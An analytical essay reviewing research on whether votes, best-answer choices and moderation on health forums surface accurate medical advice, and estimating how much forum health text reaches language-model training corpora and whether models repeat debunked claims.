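There is only weak evidence that votes and "best answer" marks reliably pick out sound advice. If they did, a reader could skip the rest of a thread and a developer could leave it out of a training corpus. Askers choose badly even when every answer comes from a doctor, and voting does not seem to predict which sites have better advice. A crowd of laypeople can correct individual mistakes, but probably only if most of them already know the right answer.

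### Patients choosing between doctors

The largest test comes from 120ask.com, the Chinese site where doctors compete for a patient's reward. *A Bitter Pill to Swallow?* (Chen and Walker, 2023) analysed three months of patients' choices, covering about 497,000 answers to 114,000 questions. A panel of independent physicians rated some 13,000 of the answers and found 6% were low quality. Patients were as likely to choose the best answer as the worst. They did even worse with questions about cancer, internal medicine and children.

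This is less alarming than it sounds, because "worst" only means the worst of the answers given. Questions had 4.4 answers on average, so if low-quality answers were spread randomly, about three quarters of questions had none (0.94^4.4 ≈ 0.76). For those questions, a patient could reward the worst answer and still get acceptable advice.

In a 2020 working version of *A Bitter Pill to Swallow?*, patients who received poor advice chose it over a high-quality alternative up to 15% of the time. Someone choosing at random from four or five answers, one of them poor, would pick the poor one 20% to 25% of the time. So patients may avoid plainly bad answers a little more often than chance would predict. But the lower rate could also arise because questions with a poor answer may have had more answers to choose from.

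Chen and Walker point out that the site gives patients no way to tell which advice is better. Doctors do not review one another's answers, and the site's reputation score was unrelated to the quality of a doctor's advice. Patients therefore rely on surface cues, which gives doctors a reason to be agreeable instead of accurate. Chen and Walker also found that some of the people answering were drug promoters and spammers, and concluded that such platforms make patients more likely to avoid care.

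None of this research tested voting on Reddit. On 120ask.com only the asker picks the best answer, while on a subreddit any reader can vote, including clinicians. Reddit voters can also favour a reply because a doctor wrote it, which doesn't help askers choose on 120ask.com, where every answer comes from a doctor. But replies on an open forum probably vary more in quality, so a bad choice there could do more harm.

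### Sites with voting and sites without

Ameri and colleagues compared nine platforms, including Yahoo Answers, Quora, WebMD and the paid site JustAnswer. They drew 100 question-and-answer pairs from each in July and August 2014. Two British physicians, who did not know which site a pair came from, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, objectivity, readability and the credibility of any sources. The physicians agreed fairly well on the 90 pairs they both rated, with an intraclass correlation of 0.76 (1 would be perfect agreement).

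The researchers then looked for features that predicted the average score. They used LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Across the 834 answers analyzed, the answerer's expertise had the largest coefficient, at 0.48. Payment followed at 0.40, and a reputation outside the site, which an answerer might want to protect, at 0.28. Voting and the sites' internal reputation systems both had coefficients of zero.

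That zero is weaker evidence than a sample of 834 answers would normally provide. A site either has voting or lacks it, so the study compares only nine sites on this point. LASSO also tends to drop a feature that overlaps with others, and voting may well go together with free access and amateur answerers. The result means that voting added nothing to the prediction beyond what the other features contributed.

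Voting could help readers by moving good answers to the top, even if a site's answers are no better on average than its rivals'. Testing this would require comparing high-voted and low-voted answers to the same question, which Ameri and colleagues did not do.

They do offer a convincing reason to expect little from votes. A patient often can't judge medical advice even after following it, whereas a hotel guest knows by morning whether the room was noisy. Economists call such advice a credence good. If the man with the bleeding uses the cream and the bleeding stops for a week, he may return to the thread and say it worked. But neither he nor the people who upvote his report can know whether the cream did anything.

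### How laypeople's choices compare with professionals'

Users' judgements on Yahoo Answers were somewhat better than those on 120ask.com, though it is hard to say by how much. In *Quality and clarity of health information on Q&A sites* (Chu, Huang and colleagues, 2018), nurses and library professionals assessed 238 answers, 126 in English and 112 in Chinese, and rated 46% as poor. The answers users chose as best matched the professionals' choices 60% of the time.

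How good 60% is depends on the number of answers to choose from. With two answers, picking at random would produce a match half the time, so 60% would be only slightly better than chance. With five, it would produce a match 20% of the time, and 60% would show real judgement. A mismatch isn't always dangerous, because the user may have picked a good second-best answer. The 46% also covers more than inaccuracy, since the eight criteria included readability and whether a reader could verify the answer.

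Oh and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of health answers in social Q&A*, asked 40 librarians, 40 nurses and 40 Yahoo Answers users to rate a total of 400 health answers on ten criteria, including accuracy and politeness. The librarians and nurses did not differ significantly, but the users gave higher marks on most criteria. This leniency does not show that the users ranked the answers differently, and they could still pick the best answer if they put the answers in the right order.

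Despite these doubts, researchers who build software to predict answer quality commonly treat the asker's choice as the good answer and the rest as bad. *A deep learning approach for predicting the quality of online health expert question-answering services* (2016) calls this method subjective and problematic. A developer who builds a language model's training set from votes makes the same assumption.

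### The top comment on Reddit

The skin study by Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues comes closest to testing whether Reddit's votes pick out sound advice. The researchers drew equally on r/SkinCareAddiction and r/DermatologyQuestions, and selected the most upvoted comment in each thread that named a diagnosis. Of these comments, 31% named a diagnosis that no dermatologist had given. On average, the dermatologists scored the comments 3.28 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.33 out of 5 for how misleading or dangerous they were, with 5 being the worst.

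The top comments were wrong 31% of the time, but we can't tell from this whether voting failed, because the researchers collected no lower-voted comments for comparison. If lower-voted comments were also wrong 31% of the time, votes didn't help readers find sound advice, but if they were wrong 60% of the time, choosing the top comment roughly halved the risk. Rating the second and third comments in the same threads would have largely settled the question.

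Even the 31% is hard to interpret. The three dermatologists often disagreed with one another, so a fourth looking at the same photographs would presumably also have named some diagnoses that none of them gave. On the other hand, the dermatologists could see the Reddit comment while making their own diagnosis, which may have drawn them towards it and made the comments look better than they were.

### What people reward instead

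Personal stories, sympathy and evidence all seem to help an answer win approval. Fu (2025), in *Enhancing vaccine communication in social Q&A*, analysed 875 answers to 511 vaccine questions on Medical Sciences Stack Exchange, where the asker can accept one answer. The odds of acceptance were 1.48 times as high when an answer included personal experience, compared with 1.20 times when the writer identified as a health professional. Acknowledging the asker's concern multiplied the odds by 1.33, each data source cited by 1.31, and each piece of research cited by 1.20.

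Fu did not rate the answers for accuracy, and a sympathetic answer that includes a story can be correct. The questions also had only 1.7 answers on average, so many askers may have had only one answer to accept or ignore. In those cases, acceptance is weak evidence of how people choose between good and bad advice.

Votes also depend on how the question is worded. Peng, Yin and Zhang, in *More than Words in Medical Question-and-Answer Sites*, studied helpfulness votes on WebMD Answers and found that readers rated an answer more helpful when it was about as concrete and as emotional as the question. They suggest that reading the question prepares people for similar language, which makes a matching answer easier to take in. The man with the bleeding asked a short, practical question about a cream, and the short, practical reply about a cream matches it better than a warning about something he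 never mentioned.

*What is the Landscape of Health-Related Information on Q&A Platforms?* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports, in its summary of a literature review, that many people preferred compassionate and relatable answers even when these were not the most accurate. In discussions of topics such as cancer and vaccines, people sometimes gave more weight to reassurance than to scientific evidence. This is a particular problem for alarm symptoms, because sound advice about them is often frightening.

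Fluent writing can hide errors too. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated answers from doctors on an online health platform and answers from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. The inaccurate AI answers scored about as well as the doctors' answers. Accuracy may still have affected the ratings, because participants rated the accurate AI answers higher for validity and trustworthiness.

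Engagement is a poor measure of approval because it can include people arguing against a claim. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which cancer misinformation often attracted disproportionately high engagement. In the paper's own data, 1,730 posts from cancer subreddits that two language models both classified as misinformation, 32% questioned the claim, 29% accepted it, and another 20% did both.

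Timing probably matters too, because an early reply has longer to collect votes. Suppose 100 people read the thread about the bleeding on the first evening, when the only reply recommends the cream, and 20% of them upvote it. Another 100 read it the next day, after the physician has replied recommending an examination. Again 20% upvote the cream, but 30% upvote the physician's reply. The cream finishes with 40 votes and the examination with 30, although the people who saw both replies preferred the examination. To overtake the cream, the physician would need votes from more than 40% of the later readers.

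This example assumes that later readers ignore the existing scores and read both replies. In practice, the higher-scoring reply is easier to see, which would widen its lead.

### When other people's opinions help

There is some experimental evidence that seeing what others think improves people's answers. In *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* (Lau and Coiera, 2008), Australian university students each answered six health questions, such as whether vitamin C helps prevent colds, then searched three reputable medical sources and answered again. They then saw a summary of earlier participants' post-search answers and could change their own.

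The analysis covered 928 responses from 211 students. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 61.2% to 82.0%, and the summary raised it further to 85.3%. After seeing the summary, students corrected 45 wrong answers and abandoned 14 right ones. The increase after the summary narrowly missed significance in a test that treated the answers before and after it as separate groups (p = 0.051). A test of the changes in answers, which suits this design better, gave p < 0.001.

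Lau, Kwok and Coiera (2011), in *How Online Crowds Influence the Way Individual Consumers Answer Health Questions*, used the same experiment to study how the majority influenced students' answers. Students who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 25.7% of the time, while those who agreed with it changed their answer 1.7% of the time. The influence grew with the number of people who disagreed with the student. For most questions, nobody changed an answer until 10 to 35 others had taken part.

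This experiment is hard to apply to forums because the majority was right in 99.3% of cases, so it barely tested what people do when the crowd is wrong. If they follow the crowd just as readily then, a popular mistake on a forum will spread in the same way. Unsure people would be most at risk, and many people who ask for help on a forum are unsure. In the experiment, students with little confidence changed 34.4% of their answers after seeing the summary, compared with 5.9% for confident students.

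The crowd was also right because its members had just searched good sources. Before searching, only 19.8% answered the vitamin C question correctly, and 33.0% knew whether low-carbohydrate diets lead to greater long-term weight loss. After searching, the figures were 61.3% and 62.6%. Forum voters have often not looked anything up, so they may resemble these students before the search more than after it.

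Extra votes help only if the typical voter is more likely to prefer the sounder reply. Suppose each voter independently has a 60% chance of preferring the sounder of two replies. A majority of three voters will then prefer it about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. If each voter's chance is only 40%, a majority of 101 voters will prefer the less sound reply about 98% of the time. Voters who copy one another add less information than this calculation assumes.

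Many threads get far fewer than 101 votes. Zhao and colleagues found that posts on r/medical_advice had an average score of only 2 and an average of 3.3 comments. If comments attract as few votes as posts do, one or two people often decide which reply appears first. The study also set the minimum score at zero, so in data of this kind a reply that many readers downvoted can look the same as one that nobody noticed.

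Ratings of doctors are more encouraging than ratings of single answers. The American Marketing Association's *Finding the Right Doctor* (2023) reports that patients' online ratings of physicians rise with the physicians' credentials, their adherence to clinical guidelines and their patients' outcomes. So lay judgement can track medical quality in some settings. But these patients had met the doctor, and a rating can combine many visits, while a forum voter has only a few lines of text. On 120ask.com, where patients judged doctors by their written answers, the reputation score showed no such relationship.

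Votes may help most on a mixed forum if voters prefer answers from people with credentials. Fu cites a 2020 study by Sharon and colleagues in which answers from self-identified health professionals were twice as likely to become the best answer. Since expertise was the strongest predictor of quality in the comparison of nine sites, this preference should favour sound advice, but only if the professionals are genuine. On Reddit, that depends on moderators checking their credentials.

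### How much bad advice selection can remove

Even when users prefer good answers, a fair amount of the advice they choose is bad. Let *b* be the share of answers that are bad, and suppose a good answer is *r* times as likely to be chosen as a bad one. The share of chosen answers that are bad is then *b* / (*b* + *r*(1 − *b*)).

If 6% of answers are bad, as on 120ask.com, and people choose without regard to quality (*r* = 1), 6% of the chosen answers will be bad. If people favour good answers two to one, the share falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 2 × 0.94), or about 3%. The table applies the same formula to two higher starting rates: 24% inappropriate advice on the defibrillator board and 46% poor answers on Yahoo Answers. These rates measure different things, so the table shows only the effect of selection, not how the sites compare.

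| Bad answers before selection | Bad answers favoured 2 to 1 | No preference | Good answers favoured 2 to 1 | Good answers favoured 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11.3% | 6% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 24% | 38.7% | 24% | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| 46% | 63.0% | 46% | 29.9% | 7.8% |

Nobody has measured *r* well for votes on a large health forum. The 120ask.com results suggest that *r* is near 1 when askers choose between doctors, and perhaps a little higher when one answer is clearly poor. Where people prefer reassurance to a warning, *r* could fall below 1, which would make the chosen answers worse than average.

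The formula is also somewhat optimistic, because it treats all the answers as one large pool. Voters choose within a thread, and if every reply there is bad, they can only choose a bad one. With 6% bad answers and a two-to-one preference for good ones, the top answer would be bad in 3.5% of threads with four replies and 4.1% of threads with two. Voting makes no difference in a thread with one reply. These figures assume that bad replies are spread at random, but on the Polish stomach and bowel forum they came in clusters, so threads with bad replies had fewer sound ones to choose from than the figures assume.

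## Does moderation make the advice more accurate?

Moderation probably makes advice somewhat more accurate, but no study appears to have compared the accuracy of a forum's advice before and after moderation. The best evidence comes from a comparison of two Facebook groups, in which the group led by experts had fewer errors and more corrections. But an unmoderated mailing list had far fewer errors than either group, so accuracy may depend more on a forum's members than on its moderators.

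### A mailing list that corrected itself

The breast cancer list with an error rate of 0.22% had no moderators. *Accuracy and self correction of information* (Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam, 2006) used it to test whether forum members correct one another without supervision. The list had about 500 members, including people with breast cancer, their families and friends, and a few health professionals. Its only control was a daily message limit, according to *Some background on the list* (Lynch, 2006).

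A general practitioner read 4,600 messages from early 2005 and picked out 32 statements that might be false or misleading. Two other doctors, one of them a breast cancer surgeon, checked these against the medical literature, and the three agreed that 10 were false or misleading. Members had already corrected seven of the 10, on average within four and a half hours. A correction counted only if it addressed the specific statement and gave the right facts. Esquivel and colleagues concluded that online forums can police themselves.

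Ten errors are too few to estimate the correction rate precisely. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. One member also made three of the seven corrections, all about drug expiry. Nobody looked for errors that the general practitioner had missed.

The study also excluded statements phrased as opinions or questions. "I believe it's just piles" would not have counted as an error, even though it would have reassured the man with the bleeding just as much.

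Dhatariya (2006) objected in *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list* that breast cancer is common and gets a lot of attention online and in the media. Dhatariya, a consultant endocrinologist, had seen a great deal of ignorance about rarer conditions, but described this experience as anecdotal.

The objection is plausible, because a correction requires at least one reader who knows the right answer and posts it. Suppose each reader independently has a 1% chance of doing so. With 300 readers, the chance that someone corrects an error is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With 30 readers, it is about 26%. Posts about a rare disease have fewer readers, and each reader is probably also less likely to know the answer.

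### Two Facebook groups with many uncorrected errors

Bizzotto, Schulz and de Bruijn (2023), in *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction*, found much more misinformation in two Italian Facebook groups for mental health. They drew two threads per month from each group between 2019 and 2021, which gave them 144 threads with 1,534 posts and comments. Two psychologists judged 26.1% of these statements inaccurate. In 58% of the threads, there was at least one error and nobody tried to correct any. Members and moderators made 83 corrections, about one for every five inaccurate statements.

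Some of the contrast with the breast cancer list comes from this study's broader definition of error. More than half of the 401 inaccurate statements were what the study calls context misinformation, meaning that the writer lacked the knowledge or standing to make them. For example, one member might suggest that another has an anxiety disorder, which could well be true. Only 118 statements, or 7.7% of all statements, were classed as false because they lacked scientific evidence, but that is still about 35 times the rate on the breast cancer list.

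The study may also have missed some corrections, because it covered only comments posted directly under the opening post, not the replies to them. People often correct a comment by replying to it, so some errors counted as uncorrected may have been corrected in the replies.

Even so, these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. *Wisdom of Two Crowds* (Bozarth, Im and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which only about 15% of Reddit posts with false claims received a comment disputing them. That is much closer to the Facebook result than to the seven out of ten on the mailing list.

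The mailing list's low error rate and high correction rate may have the same cause. Members who know a disease well make few mistakes and notice other people's. If most members of a group share a misconception, they will repeat it often and rarely correct it, so corrections would be rarest on the forums with the most errors.

### Expert-led and peer-led groups

One of the two Facebook groups had expert leaders and about 12,000 members, and the other had peer leaders and about 5,500. The expert-led group did better on every measure in the table. The last row is the second row minus the next-to-last row.

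| Measure | Peer-led group | Expert-led group |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that were inaccurate | 224 of 692 (32.4%) | 177 of 842 (21.0%) |
| Threads with an error in which someone corrected one | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 19 of 53 (35.8%) |
| Same, where the opening post contained an error | 9 of 28 (32.1%) | 11 of 17 (64.7%) |
| Same, where errors appeared only in the comments | 1 of 32 (3.1%) | 8 of 36 (22.2%) |

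Errors in the opening post were much more likely to be corrected than errors in comments. Bizzotto and colleagues suggest that this is because more people see the opening post. The missing replies could also explain part of the difference, because they would mostly have corrected errors in comments. Either way, errors by the people answering questions were less likely to be corrected, because they appear in comments. A passing expert might well have corrected the wrong assumption in the question from the man with the bleeding, but the bad advice about the cream came in a comment.

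The study can't show that expert leadership caused the difference, because it compared only one group of each kind. The expert-led group may have attracted better-informed members, or its members may have discussed easier subjects. The evidence on opening posts is also weaker than the paper reports. It gives p < 0.001 for the difference between 32.1% and 64.7%, but a chi-squared test on the paper's counts gives about 0.03.

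Moderators corrected others more often than members did, but made errors at about the same rate. Of the moderators' 61 statements, 18% corrected an error and 25% contained one, compared with 5% and 26% for members. The paper doesn't separate the expert moderators from the peers, so the experts' error rate may be lower than 25%. Members made 72 of the 83 corrections because they far outnumbered moderators.

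These counts don't measure whether the asker believed a correction. They also leave out any errors that moderators deleted before the researchers collected the threads, which could partly explain why the expert-led group looked more accurate.

### Removing bad advice

Moderators can only remove bad advice if they find it. Bozarth and colleagues interviewed 18 Reddit moderators in 2022 about COVID-19 misinformation, and almost all of them relied heavily on members to report it. One said that moderators mostly didn't notice a post unless someone reported it. About a third of the subreddits also used software to search for suspicious keywords or links.

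Reports come from the same readers who vote. Someone who upvotes the reply about the cream won't report it, and the physician who disagrees may post a correction instead of reporting it. Every moderator in the study had also seen people abuse the report button. One called it a "big disagreement button", and half of them considered the abuse a significant problem.

Moderators who found a false post also considered whether the writer meant well and how much harm the post could do. Several preferred to educate people who were sincerely mistaken, and one of these moderators left the mistaken messages up. The member who recommended the cream was presumably sincere, so a moderator like this might leave the reply up and add a comment. This treats the member reasonably, but a model trained on the thread would learn from the advice whatever the member intended.

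Specialist moderators are also short of time. Wood, Karampatakis and colleagues interviewed all six moderators of a British asthma forum, four of them respiratory nurses, for *Moderators' Experiences of the Safety and Effectiveness of Patient Engagement* (2025). The moderators deleted dangerous advice and added warnings to dubious advice. The forum received only about 750 posts a month, but the nurses had about an hour each weekday for it and admitted that they missed things. At weekends, the only moderator checking new posts was a volunteer with asthma.

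How much moderation helps depends on how many of the harmful replies moderators find. Suppose 80 of a forum's 1,000 replies are harmful, and moderators delete half of these along with 2% of the other replies. The share of harmful replies falls from 8% to about 4.2%. If they delete only a fifth of the harmful replies, the share falls to about 6.6%. Neither interview study measured how much bad advice moderators caught or how much sound advice they deleted, so we don't know which figure is more realistic.

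### Sending people to a doctor

A moderator who isn't allowed to give medical advice can tell the asker to see a doctor, which is the right answer for the man with three weeks of bleeding. *Clinical questions in online health communities* (Huh, 2015) studied moderators who gave this answer to discourage clinical questions, and found that their replies were strongly associated with the end of the thread.

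It isn't clear whether ending the thread helps or harms the asker. If the next reply would have recommended a cream, the asker is better off without that reply. But Huh found that members mostly gave constructive tips and urged people to see doctors instead of attempting a diagnosis. Members of the Polish stomach and bowel forum also often recommended seeing a doctor. A member who has had the same symptom may persuade a man who is reluctant to see a doctor more easily than a moderator's standard message would.

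The association may not be causal either. Moderators may have stepped in mainly on questions that other members couldn't answer, and those threads might have ended anyway. Huh concluded that moderators and members should handle clinical questions together, but the study's abstract includes no comparison of thread accuracy with and without a moderator's reply.

### Verifying clinicians

Checking credentials can help readers decide whom to believe, though it doesn't remove errors. Answerers' expertise was the best predictor of answer quality across nine sites, so a genuine clinician's tag should be useful. But nobody seems to have tested whether tagged replies on a subreddit are more accurate than the replies around them.

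The tags themselves may also be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues report that r/medical_advice checks employment badges, but also that it lacks robust verification because users identify themselves. Even an accurate tag doesn't show that a particular reply is sound, since a nurse with a genuine badge may answer a question far outside their field.

### Automated replies

Software could in principle read every post, which no volunteer can do. *Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums* (Sager, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) describes models trained to detect misinformation about tanning and essential oils. The models were right 95% to 100% of the time on test posts. A bot would then post a prepared answer based on advice from the American Academy of Dermatology.

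However, the test measured whether a model could recognise a topic. The researchers labelled every post on r/tanning and r/essentialoils as misinformation, along with r/Dermatology posts that contained certain keywords. They treated the remaining r/Dermatology posts as valid. Two medical students had read over 350 posts and found enough misinformation on r/tanning and r/essentialoils to justify labelling every post there as misinformation. The researchers removed the search keywords before training, but other words still revealed the topic. One model relied on "diffuser" and "blends" to identify essential oils, and on "bronzer" to identify tanning.

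A model can score perfectly on this test without distinguishing good advice from bad. Sager and colleagues acknowledge that their bot might reply to a post that says "avoid tanning". They accepted such false alarms because they thought missing misinformation would be worse. A similar bot for piles would probably respond to both the member who recommended the cream and the physician who recommended an examination.

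The bots never posted on a live forum, so the study couldn't show whether anyone would read or believe them. Readers might learn to ignore a bot that often corrects people who are right. On Reddit, its replies would also need upvotes to stay visible, and they would compete for those upvotes with the advice they were meant to correct.

### Why there is no before-and-after comparison

WebMD, an American health site, dismissed the staff moderators of its patient communities at the end of 2012, which created a good opportunity for a before-and-after comparison. Huh, Marmor and Jiang (2016), in *Lessons Learned for Online Health Community Moderator Roles*, downloaded posts from both periods and found no significant difference in how much people posted, although activity had already been declining for years. Some members said they missed the moderators' medical information, while others thought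 the moderators were useless or even harmful.

The researchers did not rate the accuracy of the posts. Doing so would have been the most direct test so far, but it might have shown that losing the dismissed staff had little effect on accuracy, because they had no clinical background and were not allowed to give medical consultations.

Research on whether moderation makes advice more accurate is scarce. *Successful Moderation in Online Patient Communities* notes that there is little academic work on what makes such moderation effective. Deleted posts are also hard to obtain. For example, *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset for studying Reddit before and after moderators intervene, covers a peak in removals in June 2022 but doesn't contain the removed posts. Without the deleted posts, researchers can't tell whether moderators removed mostly bad advice or a fair amount of good advice too.

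### What a scraped copy keeps

Evidence from Reddit shows directly that an early copy can keep text that moderators later remove. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) saved comments as people posted them, then checked which ones moderators had taken down, and so recovered the text of 4.6 million removed comments from a ten-month period.

How much removed text a crawler captures depends heavily on when it copies the forum. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) rechecked 452,000 Reddit comments more than two months after they were posted. About 93% of the comments that moderators had removed by then had disappeared within the first week. A crawler that arrives after a week would therefore miss most of the removed text, while one that arrives within minutes could save nearly all of it, except posts that bots delete immediately. These figures cover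 many kinds of subreddit, and moderators may take longer to remove bad medical advice, which is often polite and harder to recognise than abuse.

Pushshift, a Reddit archive that many researchers use, collects posts in real time. According to *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), it later replaces the text of posts that human moderators took down with a note that they were removed. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) uses these notes to count removals across 50,690 subreddits. A developer who trained on the archive would get the removed advice only if they had saved a copy before the text was replaced. Removed health advice may have reached a training corpus this way, but this is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured how much of it has.

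A correction can be lost even when no one deletes it, if the training data separates it from the advice it corrects. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, compares three ways of preparing Reddit text: joining a whole thread into one document, joining parts of it, and treating every post and comment as a separate document. Models trained on separate posts and comments performed better on general tests. The paper suggests that the formatting needed for whole threads may have brought in unwanted text, such as short and repeated comments.

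Splitting the invented thread this way puts the reply about the cream in one document and the physician's correction in another. The model can still learn from the correction, because "three weeks of bleeding needs an examination" makes sense on its own, whereas "That's wrong, don't listen to him" would teach it nothing about piles. But even the physician's reply no longer shows which claim it was meant to correct. This probably makes corrections less useful in training, although the Dolma comparison did not test medical accuracy.

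If a moderator edits a warning into the bad post itself, as the asthma nurses sometimes did, the warning should stay with the error even when the thread is split up. Only copies made before the edit would lack it.

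## How much forum health text do training corpora hold, and do models repeat its errors?

Health forum text probably makes up about 0.6% of a cleaned web corpus, or roughly a tenth of the health text in it. Models repeat false medical claims that appear in their training corpora. But the most detailed study of this found those claims mainly on commercial health sites, personal blogs and news sites, so it is little evidence that models get their medical errors from forums.

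### Forum text in open corpora

Few corpora come with a useful list of their contents. RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, combines several named sources, such as Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, but many newer corpora consist almost entirely of pages from Common Crawl. Someone has to classify those pages to find out how much of such a corpus is forum text.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, did this for 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. They had a large model label sample pages by topic and by format, then trained two small classifiers to imitate it. Health accounted for 6.5% of the tokens. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3%, and question-and-answer forums another 0.8%. (Comment sections and discussion forums share a category because models had trouble telling them apart.)

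The paper gives no figure for health text on forums. But topic and format were close to statistically independent, so multiplying their shares, 6.5% × (8.3% + 0.8%), gives a reasonable estimate of about 0.6% of all tokens. Forums would then supply about 9% of the health text, close to the tenth assumed in the earlier example about bleeding. The estimate could be too high, because it counts readers' comments under news articles as forum text. It could also be too low if health is a more common topic on forums than on other websites.

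Developers usually filter web text for quality before training on it, and their choice of filter changes these shares. Wettig and colleagues measured what two popular filters select. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. The DCLM filter selects pages that resemble a set of example texts, which included posts from the subreddit r/ExplainLikeImFive, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). The last row of the table multiplies the health share by the sum of the two forum shares.

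| Share of tokens | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Health forum text (estimate) | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Both filters seem to raise the share of health forum text. FineWeb-Edu favours health pages strongly enough to outweigh its tendency to remove forum pages. DCLM favours forum pages, which isn't surprising because its classifier was trained partly on Reddit. These estimates are less certain than the first one because a filter might treat health forums differently from other forums.

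Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, found that about 4% of a deduplicated version of RedPajama, or 25.1 billion tokens, was medical. More than 95% of those tokens came from web crawls, and only 9.5 million tokens came from Stack Exchange, the one source made up of question-and-answer sites. Removing the sources labeled as forums would therefore hardly change how much forum text a model learns from.

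Felipe and colleagues probably undercounted forum posts. They trained their classifier to recognize medical text from PubMed abstracts, encyclopedia entries and collections of medical questions, and its non-medical examples included casual writing from the web. It might therefore classify a thread titled "Best cream for piles?" as non-medical. They also used a language model to score each document for safety from 1 to 5, and 62% of documents scored 5. Among the texts about cancer, 1.8% scored 2 or less. But clinicians checked only 60 documents, and the model missed a few cases that another rater had considered unsafe.

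French corpora are broadly similar. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) classified less than 10% of each of three large collections as medical, and they describe this medical text as a mixture of clinical writing, wellness blogs and commercial health pages.

Common Crawl pages make up 4.51 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix for *Olmo 3*. If 0.6% of those tokens are health forum text, the mix contains about 27 billion tokens of it, more than twice Felipe and colleagues' estimate for PubMed. If 4.4% of that text is harmful, the same share as among replies on the Polish stomach and bowel forum, the mix contains about 1.2 billion tokens of harmful forum advice, or 0.02% of the total. Applying these rates to Olmo 3 is guesswork, because its developers used their own filters and one Polish forum can't represent the web. Still, the estimate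 suggests that a corpus can contain a lot of harmful advice even when that advice is a tiny fraction of the text.

Reddit was a separate source in the original Dolma corpus but isn't one in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The 100-billion-token stage that follows pretraining includes 5.9 billion tokens from a set called Reddit To Flashcards. The share of forum text in pretraining is therefore a poor guide to how much a model gets in later stages, where developers use less text and choose it more deliberately.

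Better estimates should be possible. The company Essential AI labelled all 23.6 billion documents in Essential-Web by subject, page type and technical correctness. Searching these labels for health discussions with low correctness scores would be easy. But a model assigned these labels too, so clinicians would need to check a sample.

### Licensed posts and medical dialogues

Companies can also buy forum text. In 2024 Reddit signed agreements giving Google and OpenAI access to its posts. Licensed data can keep the vote scores and the tags identifying clinicians, which a crawled copy often loses, so a developer could pick out corrections by verified physicians or favour the replies with the most votes. The companies haven't published how they use the posts in training or how many concern health.

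Medical dialogue sets are a more direct route from forum to model. ChatDoctor, a medical chatbot from 2023, was fine-tuned from Meta's small model LLaMA 7B on about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from the site HealthCareMagic, then tested on exchanges from a similar site, iCliniq. Doctors wrote the answers, so the advice is probably better than on an open forum. But a fine-tuning set has much less other text to dilute a bad answer than a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens. If 6% of the answers were low quality, the rate physicians found on 120ask.com, the set would contain about 6,000 poor answers for the model to imitate. Testing against iCliniq doctors' replies might not reveal this, because doctors on both sites could have the same bad habits.

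The developers of the largest models disclose very little about their training data. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collected what they had made public about several models. Mistral gave no explicit details about the corpus for its 24-billion-parameter model. Alibaba said Qwen 2.5's corpus held up to 18 trillion tokens. Meta described its data as a new mix of public internet text, and OpenAI listed web pages and material from data partnerships among the sources for GPT-4o. Nobody could work out the share of forum text from these descriptions. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that disclosure is becoming rarer as corpora grow. Researchers who want to compare a model's errors with its training text therefore mostly have to use open models, which tend to be weaker than the ones in popular chatbots.

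### Twelve disputed claims

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, made the comparison for twelve disputed or debunked medical claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. They tested four general models with 7 to 11 billion parameters: Alpaca, Flan T5, OLMo Instruct and LLaMA 3.1 Instruct. For each claim, they asked the models a direct question ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and a presuppositional question, which takes the claim for granted ("How does X cause Y?"). One of the researchers then classified each answer as denying the claim, supporting it or neither.

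| Answers from the four general models | Denied the claim | Supported it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 85% | 10% | 4% |
| Presuppositional questions | 54% | 31% | 13% |

If each model answered each question once, there were 48 answers of each kind, so about 5 supported the claim after a direct question and about 15 after a question that presupposed it. The sample is small, but the difference is large and plausible. When asked directly, all four models correctly answered that no reliable data supports treating cancer with chelation, which removes metals from the blood. When asked how chelation treats cancer, Flan T5 answered that doctors use it for cancer, and two other models' answers hinted that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence.

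People who ask for medical help often word their questions this way. The man with the bleeding assumed he had piles, so the 31% figure may be more relevant to him than the 10% figure.

Jia and colleagues also tested models with extra training on medical material such as PubMed articles and clinical guidelines. These models supported the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that presupposed them. Given the small numbers, these rates are about the same as those of the general models.

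### Counting documents for and against a claim

Jia and colleagues next measured how often documents in the training corpora support each claim. They searched Dolma, RedPajama and C4, an older and smaller collection of web pages, for all documents containing both keywords, for example "vaccines" and "autism". Many of these mention the two words in unrelated places, so the researchers scanned them for documents in which the words occur within 200 characters of each other, and kept at most 100. GPT-4o then labelled each one as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear.

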